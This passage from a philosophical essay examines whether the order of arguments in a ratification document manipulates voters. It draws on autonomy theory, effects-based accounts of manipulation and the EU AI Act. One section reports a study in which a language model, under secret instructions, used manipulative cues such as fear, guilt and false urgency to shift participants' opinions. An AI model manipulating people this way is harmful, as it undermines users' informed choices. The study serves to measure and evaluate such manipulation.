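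Order can be part of the evidence. A child who sees her mother laugh and then scowl has learned something different from a child who sees a scowl turn into a laugh. Horne and Livengood argue that anyone who thinks order should never matter must explain whether the first child saw two things, a laugh and a scowl, or one thing, a laugh turning into a scowl. If the time of each event counts as part of what she saw, then order is relevant.

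There is a mathematical version of the issue. On the standard Bayesian account, a person who becomes certain of two facts should end up with the same degree of belief in either order. Jeffrey's rule, which Horne and Livengood also mention, deals with evidence she is unsure about. If *p* is a hypothesis and *e* is the evidence, then:

new belief in *p* = (belief in *p* given *e*) × (new belief in *e*) + (belief in *p* given not-*e*) × (new belief in not-*e*)

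Suppose a woman is waiting for a friend who drives a red car. She thinks an approaching car is 90 per cent likely to be her friend's if it is red, and 10 per cent likely if it is not. One glimpse through fog leaves her 80 per cent confident that the car is red, and another leaves her 40 per cent confident. If the 40 per cent glimpse comes last, her confidence that the car is her friend's ends at 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42. If the 80 per cent glimpse comes last, it ends at 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

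One may object that the two sequences don't contain the same evidence, because a glimpse that brings her down from 80 to 40 is a different experience from one that leaves her at 40 to begin with. In any case, the example has little bearing on the fifteen, because it gives the advantage to whatever comes last, while layout A helps the principle by putting its supporting arguments first.

Schwitzgebel has replied to each part of the criticism. He agrees that it would be silly to reject every source of knowledge that order affects, but says that the size and frequency of the effects matter. In his experiments with Cushman, order typically shifted opinion by 10 to 20 per cent. He accepts that novices might learn from an earlier case, but thinks that few professional philosophers learned anything from a short questionnaire that would justify changing their minds about whether Push and Switch are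 equivalent. The philosophers answered the question about the doctrine of double effect only after seeing all the cases, so that result is an ordering effect even by his critics' definition.

The point about size is good. We trust memory despite its order effects because we can often check it against diaries and other people, and it usually passes. We have no comparable check on whether the panel's principle is right. The point about double effect is weaker than it first appears, because the result did not recur when Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about the doctrine again in 2015. The effects that did recur were on intermediate ratings, and Horne and Livengood would call them updating effects.

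They also think that reading a pair of dilemmas is unlikely to change philosophers' beliefs for long, and so unlikely to matter outside the laboratory. Schwitzgebel agrees that the change is probably brief but says its brevity worries him, because opinions that shift from one occasion to the next are a poor basis for a theory.

By Horne and Livengood's definition, the panel's 15-point gap is a genuine ordering effect, since everyone reads every argument before voting. This rules out the simplest defence, that members under A and B updated on different information. Still, a principle strict enough to condemn these votes would also condemn a great many others.

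### Learning from an earlier case, or staying consistent with it

We can't reliably infer why order affects people from when they answer. Someone who sees Push first may realise that saving more lives doesn't always justify killing, and then notice that this applies to the man on the side-track in Switch. Someone else may have no new thought about Switch but not want to treat it differently from a similar case she has just condemned. Both people give the same two ratings. Experts are less likely than novices to learn a new principle from the first case, but it can still remind them of one they already know.

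Consistency requires only that a person's two verdicts fit together, while a sound lesson gives her a reason to think one of them is better.

The same two explanations could apply to the panel. Readers might learn something from Layout A that helps them understand the objections, such as the difference between caring less about future people and being less sure how to help them. Or the layout might lead them to form an early opinion that they then defend.

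Horne and colleagues tested whether a counterexample can change a moral belief. Participants rated their agreement with the belief, later read a dilemma known as Transplant, in which a surgeon could kill one healthy person and use the organs to save five others, and then rated the belief again. To keep participants from simply adjusting their new rating to fit the earlier one, the researchers mixed the belief in with many other controversial beliefs and the dilemma with many other dilemmas. They also labelled only the ends of the rating scale, which would have made an earlier answer hard to remember. The ratings are therefore more likely to reflect what people believed at the time, though participants may still have wanted to make the belief fit their verdict on the dilemma.

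An experiment could separate the two explanations for the panel's document by giving readers layout A or B at random and asking half of each group for a provisional vote halfway through. If readers defend their early opinions, voting halfway should make those opinions harder to give up, and the gap might grow from 15 points to 25. If A's order teaches readers something, the vote should not change what they learn, and the gap should stay at about 15. An 80 per cent chance of detecting such an increase at the usual significance level would require about 750 readers in each of the four groups.

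A second stage could follow the next day with the readers who had not cast a provisional vote. Each would read the other layout and vote again. If A teaches a lesson that B does not, those who began with A should keep it and those who began with B should now learn it, so both groups should end near 60 per cent. If people stick to their earlier votes, the groups should stay at 60 and 45 per cent. If each reading simply produces a new first impression, the two groups should swap percentages. A mixture of sticking and new impressions could bring both groups to about 52 or 53 per cent, so convergence would point to a lesson only if it happened near 60 per cent.

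Even if both groups ended near 60, layout A might teach readers a bad lesson, by leading them to treat every objection as a practical detail. That would be a mistake in Noggle's sense. But if the lesson is sound, the fifteen have responded to reasons that B's order obscures, and neither Noggle nor Gorin has grounds for saying that A manipulated them.

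## Accounts that look at effects, and the problem of a neutral baseline

Removing words such as "intentionally" from a definition of manipulation leaves a description of what happens to the influenced person. Effects-based accounts start from that description and judge an influence by the difference it makes to a person's choices, her interests or her capacity to decide well, whatever anyone intended. Layout A changes at least fifteen votes. If the principle becomes policy, the voters' taxes may also rise. Readers who start with the supporting arguments may be better or worse at assessing the objections than readers who start with the objections. A layout could do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

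### Why effects matter when minds are hard to inspect

A regulator must rely on documents and testimony to learn what a company intended, and the company has good reason to keep both vague. Even an honest company may have no intention to report, because dozens of people contributed to a design and none of them decided how it would influence users. But anyone with enough participants can measure a design's effect by showing it to half of them, showing the other half a different design, and comparing the two groups' choices. Toy safety rules work in a similar way, since inspectors do not consider whether the manufacturer meant to harm children.

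Some early definitions of manipulation leave out what the influencer wants. In 1980 Vance Kasten wrote that manipulation occurs when what a person does differs in kind from what she intends to do, and the difference is traceable to someone else in a way that means she was misled. That same year, Robert Goodin proposed asking whether an interference is deceptive and whether it goes against the person's putative will, meaning what she would presumably want.

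Both require more than a change in behaviour, and they have to, because good arguments change behaviour too. If a member votes yes because the document corrects her mistake about population growth, the document has had a large effect on her, but she has no grounds for complaint. An effects-based account therefore needs a way to tell bad effects from good ones.

Anne Barnhill's condition about self-interest is one attempt. She explains how she arrived at it in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, a workshop draft that still requires manipulation to be intentional. She starts from Noggle's idea that manipulators make people fall short of certain ideals, which she finds too broad. In one of her fictional cases, an adviser tells a president that tough-looking decisions, such as invading another country, will get him re-elected. The president becomes far more self-interested than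 he should be, but Barnhill thinks the adviser has only given him information and advice. In another, which she regards as manipulation, a father who objects to the cost of his daughter's trip to Brazil makes her feel excessively guilty about worrying her parents, and she cancels it.

Manipulation can serve a person's interests, as when a nurse flirts with a stubborn patient to get him to take his heart medicine. So the daughter's case can't be distinguished from the president's just by saying that she acts against her own interests and the president does not. Barnhill concludes that the test is whether falling short of an ideal in this way is typically bad for a person, or likely to be bad for her in the circumstances. Excessive guilt and being easily swayed by flirtation are usually bad for people, while excessive self-interest usually isn't.

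In the panel case, this condition treats equal distortions differently. Suppose the principle would raise members' taxes, layout A makes some members care more about future people than they should, and layout B makes some care too little by the same amount. Caring too much about strangers typically costs a person money, while caring too little typically saves it. So on Barnhill's account, A could be manipulative but B could not. This asymmetry may be reasonable for a father and his daughter, but it is an odd rule for a vote on what a society owes to other people.

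Barnhill's appeal to ideals is more useful here. She contrasts someone who bakes cookies before showing buyers round a house with a baker who puts fresh cookies in an open window. The smell attracts people in both cases, but it is a poor reason to buy a house and a good reason to buy a cookie. We therefore need to know what ought to influence a decision before we can treat a measured effect as evidence of manipulation.

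She also describes traits that are weaknesses only in certain contexts. Most people look for a framework to make sense of a lot of information, which usually serves them well. A politician can exploit this by overwhelming listeners with acronyms and then showing them one alarming chart. Interpreting later arguments in light of earlier ones may be a similar habit, which helps people read most documents but is a liability when they vote on ratification.

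### Measuring how many people a layout affects

Let pA be the share of readers who endorse a proposal under layout A, and pB the share under layout B. Arrangement sensitivity is then pA − pB, or 0.15 in the panel case. It measures how far the total moves, but not how many people would answer differently, because people who move in opposite directions cancel each other out. If D is the share who would answer differently, then:

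|pA − pB| ≤ D ≤ min(pA + pB, 2 − pA − pB)

To see why, suppose that a share *a* of readers would endorse the proposal only under A, *b* only under B, *c* under both and *n* under neither. Then pA = *a* + *c* and pB = *b* + *c*, so the gap between the layouts is *a* − *b*, while D = *a* + *b*. D cannot be smaller than the gap, and it equals the gap only if everyone whose answer depends on the layout is swayed in the same direction.

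The upper limit on D comes from two sums. Adding the shares who accept the proposal gives pA + pB = D + 2*c*, so D is at most pA + pB. Adding the shares who reject it gives (1 − pA) + (1 − pB) = D + 2*n*, so D is also at most 2 − pA − pB.

For the panel, D lies between 15 and 95 per cent. The visible shift is only a lower bound on D, so the fifteen members discussed so far are the fewest whose votes could depend on the layout. A shift of zero is even less informative. If half of the readers accept a proposal under each layout, D could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

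These limits assume that the two groups of readers are comparable and that the shares are exact. Developers can make the groups comparable by assigning layouts at random, but the shares will still be estimates. With 200 readers for each layout, a measured gap of 15 points would have a margin of error of about 10 points. The calculation also treats each person's answers as fixed, but an undecided reader might answer differently after reading the same layout on another day, and the order of the arguments would not be the cause.

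Knowing more about the readers can narrow the range. Suppose half of the panel are parents, of whom 90 per cent accept the principle under A and 50 per cent under B. Among the other half, the figures are 30 and 40 per cent. The totals are still 60 and 45, but D is now between 40 and 60 per cent for the parents and between 10 and 70 per cent for the others. Between 25 and 65 of the 100 members would vote differently under A and B, at least ten more than the overall gap of 15.

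### The search for a neutral baseline

These numbers don't show which layout is biased, which leads to the main objection to effects-based accounts. Every document has to present its arguments in some order, and any order may have effects. If influence is improper merely because it has effects, then every document is improper. To avoid this conclusion, an effects-based account has to specify what people would have thought without the improper influence.

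One candidate for the baseline is what the members thought before they read anything. Suppose 35 of the 100 members would have accepted the principle at that point. Layout A adds 25 acceptances and layout B adds ten, so by this standard both influence members improperly, as does any document that teaches people something. Uninformed answers are also influenced by the wording of the question and by whatever people happened to read last week. This baseline helps to measure how much a document changes opinion, but not how much of that change is improper.

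The average over different orders depends on which orders we include, even though it seems fairer because it favours no particular one. With only A and B, the average is 52.5 acceptances, and each layout is 7.5 away from it. If we add a layout that alternates the two sides and gets 60 acceptances, the average rises to 55 and A is only five away from it, though nothing about A has changed. Twelve arguments have about 479 million possible orders, many of which would be hard to follow because replies come before the points they answer. If we leave out the confusing ones, someone has to decide which those are.

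Averaging also gives equal weight to layouts that help people understand the arguments and layouts that obscure them. The average describes the panel better than it describes any one member, since a member who would vote yes under A and no under B cannot cast half a vote. It is still useful for catching designers who choose a layout because of the result it produces. If 20 equally clear layouts produce an average of 50 yes votes and the developers use the one that produces 60, they should be able to explain why.

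For an individual, it seems more natural to ask what her own standards supported before she read the document. Kasten's and Goodin's tests work roughly this way, as does the judgement that the doctor misled Ms Jackson. But panel members without a settled view have no such standard, and others may each hold conflicting views, such as that everyone counts equally and that family comes first. Taking earlier standards as the baseline would also count against influences that improve them. A man who gives up a prejudice after hearing good arguments has departed from his earlier standards, but few people would call him a victim.

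The most attractive baseline is what a person would accept if she were fully informed and reasoned well. It allows her standards to change for good reasons, and it is close to what ratification is meant to find out. Coherent extrapolated volition applies a similar idea to humanity as a whole. But a person has to take in information in some order. A layout has misled her if it leads her away from a view she would reach by any other reasonable route. If even her fully informed view would depend on the order, the baseline depends on it too.

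Nobody can observe a fully informed view directly. If members who began with different layouts came to agree after discussing the principle for a week, this would be some evidence that such a view exists, though groups can also converge on a mistake.

An effects-based account does not need a neutral baseline if it is used only to judge whether a decision is reliable. The panel's decision depends on the layout, so we can call it unreliable without calling either layout fair. If the totals had been 80 and 65, the gap would be the same, but the principle would pass with either layout and the decision would not have this problem. Unreliability is a serious criticism of the vote, but it does not show that anyone manipulated the voters, since a vote that depended on the weather would be just as unreliable.

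### Harm when the thing changed is a value

Harm may be no clearer a sign of improper influence than a changed vote, because we usually judge whether a person is worse off by what she values, and a document about future people may change that. Suppose a woman who cares mainly about her own family reads layout A, comes to care about people a century from now, and gladly pays an extra 500 euros a year in tax for flood defences that they will use. She loses 500 euros a year by her old values, but the money is well spent by her new ones. Had she read layout B, she would have kept her money and her old values, and been content. We can't settle whether she is worse off by asking her, because her answer depends on which layout she read.

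We could measure harm without using her values, for example by her health and income. That works well for an influence that makes someone ill. But it would treat the 500 euros she gave as the same kind of loss as a theft, although people who give to charity don't usually think they have harmed themselves. Or we could say that acquiring a better value benefits a person and acquiring a worse one harms her. Then we couldn't say whether layout A harmed anyone until we knew whether the principle is right, and that is the question the panel is there to answer.

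The interests of other people raise the same problem. If the principle is correct, layout A may help millions of people not yet born. But it would be strange to conclude that the developers could choose any layout they liked, as long as they turned out to be right about the principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds few, if any, defences of the view that manipulation is wrong only when and because it harms its target, since manipulation for a person's own good can also seem wrong.

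### Manipulative cues and their effects

Researchers can test an AI system by counting how often it uses manipulative methods or by measuring how much it changes people. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) did both in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They ran nine studies on public policy, investments and health supplements, with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

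Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read a set of cards, while the others had a conversation of at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. One version of the instructions required the model to use specific manipulative cues. The other didn't mention such cues and prohibited it from inventing misinformation or deceiving the participant. Participants then gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

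Another language model searched the policy conversations for eight cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3 per cent of the tested model's responses when the researchers instructed it to use them, and in 8.8 per cent when they did not. Both versions changed beliefs about policy more than the cards did, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two versions.

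In some of the other studies, explicit instructions to manipulate did lead more participants to strengthen an existing belief about investments and more to reverse an opinion about supplements. However, the researchers analysed cues only in the policy conversations, so these results do not show whether more frequent cues caused these increases.

Participants were also less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged other people or made participants doubt their environment. These are correlations, uncorrected for the number of tests, and the model may have appealed to fear or guilt mostly when a participant was already resisting. Even so, Akbulut and colleagues have good grounds for concluding that the frequency of cues does not consistently predict their effects on people.

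The choice of baseline affected the results. The cards also favoured one side, so the studies compared AI conversations with one-sided reading rather than with no influence. In the health studies, the cards contained reviews from an invented focus group and were unusually effective. Without explicit instructions to manipulate, the model strengthened fewer beliefs than these cards did. It may still have influenced people, and the same conversations might have looked persuasive next to balanced cards.

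Akbulut and colleagues call what they measured "persuasive efficacy", because legitimate persuasion may account for some of the changes. They also regard an attempt at manipulation as a harm even if it fails. For the panel's document, both kinds of measurement would be incomplete. It could avoid all eight cues in either layout, so counting cues would reveal no difference between A and B. Measuring votes would reveal the 15-point gap, but not whether manipulation caused it.

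### The EU's test of objective or effect

The EU AI Act makes effects part of a legal test. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits selling or using certain AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". For the ban to apply, the techniques must have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must lead people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

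The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's page *Prohibited practices*. An amendment to the Act that came into force on 27 July 2026 added two prohibitions to Article 5 but rolled back nothing already in force, as the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains.

The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* count a technique as purposefully manipulative if people designed it to influence behaviour in a way that undermines autonomy, or if it objectively aims to do so. Nobody has to intend harm, although the word "purposefully" seems to require intention. The guidelines also cover systems that manipulate people without any human intending it, for example because their training data contained many examples of manipulation or because manipulative answers scored well with human raters.

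Incidental manipulation does not count, as long as the provider has taken appropriate precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely. Applying "purposefully" is therefore similar to asking, as Pepp and co-authors do, whether an influence exists partly because of its effect.

The Commission states that the distortion of behaviour need not be intended. It gives the example of a chatbot built to encourage a healthy lifestyle. If the chatbot exploits users' vulnerabilities and urges them to exercise excessively without rest or water, and some of them could foreseeably have a heart attack, the ban can apply even though the provider meant them no harm. A system that makes only true statements can still fall under the ban. The Commission draws on consumer law, under which accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a person's decision.

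These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). A court could therefore read "purposefully" more narrowly.

It is debatable whether layout A uses a prohibited technique. Readers can see the order of the arguments, so it is not subliminal in the usual sense. But the Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include drawing attention to some content to prevent people from noticing other content. If A won the clarity test because it persuades, one could also argue that the selection process objectively aimed at influencing readers. The AI system also may not have deployed the technique, since it wrote both layouts but the developers chose between them.

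The requirement that people take a decision they "would not have otherwise taken" raises the problem of the baseline again. In its guidelines, the European Commission compares people's decisions in one passage with what they would normally have done without the technique, and in another with what they might have done if they had been fully aware of the influences on them. These comparisons can differ when the influence is the order of arguments. Every version of the document must present the arguments in some order, and members who knew about the order effect might still vote the same way.

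The Commission also thinks that to make an informed decision, people need to know how the AI system might affect their behaviour. None of the panel members knew that the order might affect their votes, so none was fully informed in this sense. But their ability to decide must also be substantially impaired, and authorities normally assess this for an average member of the affected group. In the consumer law that the Commission follows, the average consumer is not a statistical concept, so a 15-point gap would be evidence of impairment but would not be enough to establish it.

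The condition of significant harm is probably decisive. The Commission is mainly concerned with physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and it considers how severe, widespread and lasting the harm is. It does not list a changed opinion about future people as a harm. The principle might eventually cost people money, but many political decisions would separate the panel's vote from any tax bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* treats a causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm as a further condition of the ban. That link would be weak here.

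Article 5(1)(a) therefore probably does not prohibit layout A in any of the three versions. It might not prohibit A even if a campaigner had chosen it to win the vote. The Commission would also exempt a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, if the chatbot is unlikely to cause significant harm, though many philosophers would call its techniques manipulative. This is partly because the Commission wants authorities to interpret the prohibitions narrowly, since breaches of Article 5 carry the Act's highest fines, up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

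If layout A were likely to cause significant harm, the differences between the three versions would matter more. The Commission asks whether the provider or user of a system could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether they took appropriate measures against it. The developers in the missed version could point to their careful test, while those in the known version had measured the gap and done nothing about it.

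## Whether the person still governs herself, with or without a manipulator

The EU's test is whether a technique impairs people's ability to make an informed decision. Theories of autonomy address the broader question of what it takes for a person to govern herself. The idea comes from politics. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, the ancient Greeks used the word for self-governing city-states and, with one exception, did not explicitly apply it to persons. A city can lose its self-government because its own institutions stop working, or because a foreign power starts making its decisions. A manipulator typically does both to a person at once, by interfering with her reasoning to get his way. Nobody in the panel case was trying to get his way, so if the fifteen lost any autonomy, it was probably because of how layout A affected their reasoning.

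### Wanting to be moved by a desire

In a 1971 paper, Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are about other desires. He thought that a smoker who is content to act on his craving has the will he wants to have, while one who hates his craving and wishes it did not move him does not. Frankfurt was writing about freedom of the will, but other philosophers have turned his idea into an account of autonomy. On this account, a person governs herself when she acts on a desire she wants to act on.

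Any of the fifteen could pass this test. Suppose one of them votes yes out of concern for people a century from now, and on reflection is glad that this concern moves her. Under layout B, she would have voted no out of concern for people who are poor today, and would have been just as glad about that. She passes either way, so the test does not show that the order of the arguments determined her vote.

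In a story by Alfred Mele, psychologists brainwash Beth into valuing hard work as her colleague Ann does. Ann came to value it through years of her own reflection, but Beth now has the same values and endorses them as warmly. If a theory of self-government is based only on a person's present desires and how they fit together, its verdict must be the same for both women. Similarly, one of the fifteen may have the same attitudes when voting as a panel member who would accept the principle under either layout. Adding further levels of desire to the theory doesn't help because, as Hyun points out in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, a person's higher-order desires may themselves come from indoctrination or manipulation.

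Frankfurt accepts this consequence. He thinks that if a manipulator gives someone a whole new character, she is responsible for what she then does from that character. This is less strange than it sounds, because everyone's character comes from somewhere. Gerald Dworkin instead added a condition he called procedural independence, which requires that a person's reflection on her desires be free of influences such as manipulation, deception and the withholding of relevant information. Beth fails this condition, which is the right result. But we can't tell whether the fifteen fail it unless we already know whether the order of arguments is one of the influences that spoil reflection. The known version is easier to judge, because the developers withheld the 15-point gap, and at least some members would have considered it relevant.

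### How she came to hold the view

John Christman's theory bases autonomy on how a person came to have her desires. Roughly, she is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development, and would not have resisted had she paid attention to how it was developing. Her lack of resistance must not be due to something that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

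If a panel member watched a film of her own reading, she would see herself find the supporting arguments convincing and then read the objections a little less patiently. She might not mind. She would be more likely to object if the film also showed her reading layout B and voting no. So the result depends on whether attending to the process includes learning how it would have gone otherwise. It would also depend on the member, since some would be dismayed and others would be unbothered because they know that many of their opinions depend partly on what they happened to read first.

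Mele's own historical condition is harder to fail. He thinks Beth lacks autonomy because the psychologists bypassed her capacities to assess and modify her values, and left her with values she cannot practicably shed. The panel members used those capacities while they read, and any of them could change her mind next month. So Beth fails Mele's condition, but an effect as slight as layout A's probably would not make someone fail it.

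### Whether she would respond to other reasons

Another group of theories concerns what a person would have done if her reasons had been different. In an influential version by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, a person is morally responsible for an action only if the process that leads to it is her own and responds well enough to reasons.

To see how layout A fares, suppose each member scores the supporting arguments and the objections out of 10, then unknowingly adds one point to whichever side came first. A member who scores both sides at 6 accepts the principle under A, by 7 to 6, and rejects it under B by the same margin. If the objections had been stronger and she had scored them at 8, she would have rejected the principle under A too, by 8 to 7. A member who scores the arguments at 8 and the objections at 5 accepts it under either layout. In this example, order affects only members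 who score the two sides within a point of each other, and even they respond to larger changes in the arguments.

Fischer and Ravizza require only moderate responsiveness, and the members seem to have it. Responsiveness plausibly comes in degrees, with layout A reducing it slightly in decisions that were close anyway. If a person governed herself only when she responded to every difference in her reasons, however small, then tiredness or a poor memory would be enough to deprive her of autonomy, and hardly anyone would be autonomous.

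### Autonomy that depends on other people

Relational theories hold that autonomy depends partly on a person's relationships and social position. Some, called *substantive*, require her to have certain values, such as self-respect, or a certain standing among other people. Others, called *content-neutral*, allow an autonomous person to value anything. *Respecting the Oppressed in the Personal Autonomy Debate* (Daventry, 2020) explains that defenders of content-neutral theories often object that substantive theories disrespect oppressed people by classifying some of them as non-autonomous. A milder version of this worry applies to the panel. Fifteen adults who had thought carefully about a principle might reasonably resent being told that the order of some paragraphs had kept them from governing themselves.

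A relational theory can avoid insulting the members by finding the fault in the procedure. They depend on the developers for everything they read and the order in which they read it. Christman (2022), in *Autonomy, Respect, and Joint Deliberation*, notes that discussions of respect usually assume that those who show someone respect have no direct bearing on whether she is autonomous. That assumption seems doubtful here. Telling the members about the gap and letting them discuss it would have shown them respect and also given them more control over their votes.

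### Buss's objection

Sarah Buss argues that even deliberate manipulation has little to do with autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides her argument into two parts. First, manipulation does not take away a person's ability to choose, and typically relies on it. A con artist, for example, needs his victim to decide to hand over the money. Second, an autonomous person would not rationally reject every manipulative influence, because manipulation and deception are common in human relationships and are often harmless or even valuable. Buss's main example is romantic love, which people often encourage in each other by methods fairly called manipulative.

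Some critics reply that a person may keep her values and her ability to reason but still lose some autonomy, because false beliefs make her less able to achieve the ends she has chosen. The con artist's victim, for example, chose to invest her savings but failed to do so. Critics can also answer the second part by denying that the manipulation in courtship is wrong. In *Much Ado About Truth*, Martin and Strudler side with Kantian philosophers such as Christine Korsgaard, who think deception is wrong because it violates autonomy.

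Buss's first point seems even stronger when nobody is manipulating. The fifteen all made a choice, and they need not have believed anything false about the principle. But each presumably meant to vote on the merits, and if the order of the arguments decided her vote, she did not quite do what she meant to. Buss herself recognises that someone who authorises herself to do one thing while unknowingly doing another has, in a sense, not authorised what she is doing.

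James Stacey Taylor, in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, denies that such mistakes reduce autonomy. In his example, Seamus grew up in Scotland and knows raccoons only from cartoons, so he thinks they are a few inches long. When he first sees some in America, he calls the police to report monsters. Taylor says Seamus is directing his own actions, and that whether he does can't depend on the true size of raccoons. This is convincing about Seamus, but it doesn't fully apply to the panel. A member who thinks only the merits moved her is mistaken about her own reasoning, and Taylor agrees that facts about a person's mind help determine whether she directs herself.

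### Professor Plum and Diana's zygote

Philosophers of free will have discussed much more drastic kinds of manipulation. They want to know whether people can be morally responsible if *determinism* is true, meaning that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. *Compatibilists* say that they can. Derk Pereboom's reply consists of four cases in which Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons:

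1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to deliberate. This makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, which leads him to decide to kill her. He would not have done so otherwise.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life so that he would often reason egoistically, and this now leads him to kill her.
3. Plum's community trained him to reason in this way when he was a child.
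4. Plum grew up normally in a deterministic world, and he reasons in this way because of ordinary causes.

Pereboom describes Plum so that he meets the usual compatibilist conditions in every case. For example, Plum endorses his desire to kill White, and his deliberation responds to reasons. Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum is not responsible in the first case. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next could make Plum responsible, so Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either. Pereboom thinks the best explanation for this lack of responsibility is that factors beyond Plum's control determine his decision in all four cases. By responsibility, Pereboom means deserving blame simply for having knowingly done wrong, apart from any good the blame might do.

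Mele's zygote argument needs only one case. Diana is a goddess in a deterministic universe who wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She works out what kind of person would bring it about, assembles a zygote atom by atom, and places it in a woman called Mary. The zygote grows into Ernie, who has excellent self-control and who, thirty years later, judges it best to do exactly what Diana planned. The argument is then as follows:

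1. Because of how Diana made his zygote, Ernie does not act freely and is not responsible for what he does.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between how Ernie's zygote came about and how any zygote comes about in a deterministic universe.
3. So if determinism is true, nobody acts freely or is responsible.

Mele doesn't endorse this argument, though he thinks compatibilists need an answer to it. Some compatibilists give *soft-line* replies to such arguments, pointing to a relevant difference between manipulation and ordinary causes. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom discusses Fischer's soft-line reply that Plum is not responsible in the first case, because the process that produces his decision is not his own, but can be responsible in the second. Others, including Michael McKenna, defend *hard-line* replies.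 They accept that there is no relevant difference and reason in the opposite direction, arguing that if Plum may well be responsible in the fourth case, he may be responsible in the first.

Neither argument has much direct bearing on ordinary influence. The neuroscientists rewrite Plum's reasoning and Diana plans Ernie's whole life, whereas layout A only gives one side of an argument an advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls what happens to Plum *global* manipulation and notes that few philosophers have explored how it relates to the ordinary kind. But the method of keeping a person's psychology the same while changing where it came from does carry over to the panel.

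### Taking the manipulator away

Pereboom uses this method. He imagines that a machine that came into existence by chance affects Plum's brain exactly as the neuroscientists did, and he thinks Plum would still not be responsible. The machine excuses Plum if the button excused him by putting him in a state he could not control, but if he was excused because other people were in effect committing the murder through him, that excuse does not apply here.

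Several other things change when a machine replaces the neuroscientists. Nobody has wronged Plum, there is nobody else to punish for White's death, and Plum has no reason to fear that the neuroscientists will use him again. But his deliberation is the same in every detail, and he could not tell from the inside whether the neuroscientists or the machine had affected him.

The same substitution works for the panel. Suppose that in one town a campaigner chooses layout A because she has seen the gap and wants the principle to pass. In another town, the developers choose A because it did better in their clarity test. The members in the two towns have the same psychology and read identical documents. This suggests the following argument:

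1. The campaigner's choice of A reduces the autonomy of the fifteen entirely through what A does to their reasoning.
2. A does the same to the reasoning of the fifteen in the developers' town.
3. If an influence reduces autonomy entirely through what it does to reasoning, then anything that does the same to reasoning reduces autonomy equally.
4. So the developers' choice of A reduces the autonomy of the fifteen as much as the campaigner's does.

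The argument is valid, but it doesn't show that anyone lost autonomy. Like McKenna's reply to Pereboom, it can be run in reverse. Every document has some order, so someone may be confident that an innocently chosen order leaves readers as autonomous as they ever are. That person should conclude that the campaigner's layout doesn't damage readers' reasoning enough to reduce their autonomy either, and that whatever is wrong with the campaigner's conduct must be something else. The theories discussed above mostly support the reversed argument, because the fifteen pass Frankfurt's and Mele's tests and respond to reasons reasonably well.

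Either way, the two towns get the same verdict. Anyone who judges them differently has to reject the first premise and say that the campaigner takes something from the fifteen besides the quality of their reasoning.

### Being subject to someone else's will

Massimo Renzo's work suggests what that might be. He thinks a manipulator uses a person's capacity to act for reasons as a means to the manipulator's own ends, even when the manipulation is for her good. Suppose Irving manipulates Tonya into keeping her resolution to leave an abusive partner. Irving supports a decision she made autonomously, but in Renzo's view he still treats her as someone who is not free to choose whether and how to pursue her own ends. The campaigner uses the fifteen in this way because their deliberation is part of her plan, whereas the developers have no plan about the vote.

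Being used is a reason to complain, but it may not be a loss of autonomy. If the campaigner forgot about the vote after printing the document, the fifteen would not govern themselves any better. Patricia Greenspan explains the complaint differently, as an objection to the unfair terms of social exchange that manipulation sets up. That would make the wrong done to the fifteen more like cheating at cards than damaging their judgement.

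Taylor thinks that another person's intention can reduce autonomy. He compares three doctors whose patient refuses any medicine with sexual side effects. The first knows that a drug has such effects but lies about them because she wants the patient to take it. The second sincerely believes that the drug has none. The third knows about the effects but gives the patient a list that omits them by mistake. She is too lazy to correct the list, but she doesn't care whether he takes the drug and would tell him the truth if he asked. Taylor holds that only the first doctor takes away the patient's autonomy, because only she has decided what he will do and makes him do it.

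On this view, the campaigner reduces the autonomy of the fifteen and the developers do not. Even in the known version, the developers are more like the lazy doctor, since they keep quiet about the gap without trying to control the vote. Taylor thinks consent requires more knowledge than autonomy does, so the lazy doctor's patient can keep her autonomy without having consented to the drug. On his account, a patient has not consented to a treatment if she didn't know about a feature of it that would have made her refuse.

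Taylor's view has a problem, however. If the size of raccoons cannot affect whether Seamus directs himself, it is puzzling that a doctor's thought can affect whether her patient directs himself, when he will never know about it. Taylor answers that such facts may count only if they concern the person's own mental states, as the doctor's plan does. But suppose a computer with no mental states kept rewording the leaflet until the patient agreed to take the drug. It would have as much control over his decision as the lying doctor has. If the patient loses autonomy this way, the loss depends on control, which something without a mind can exert.

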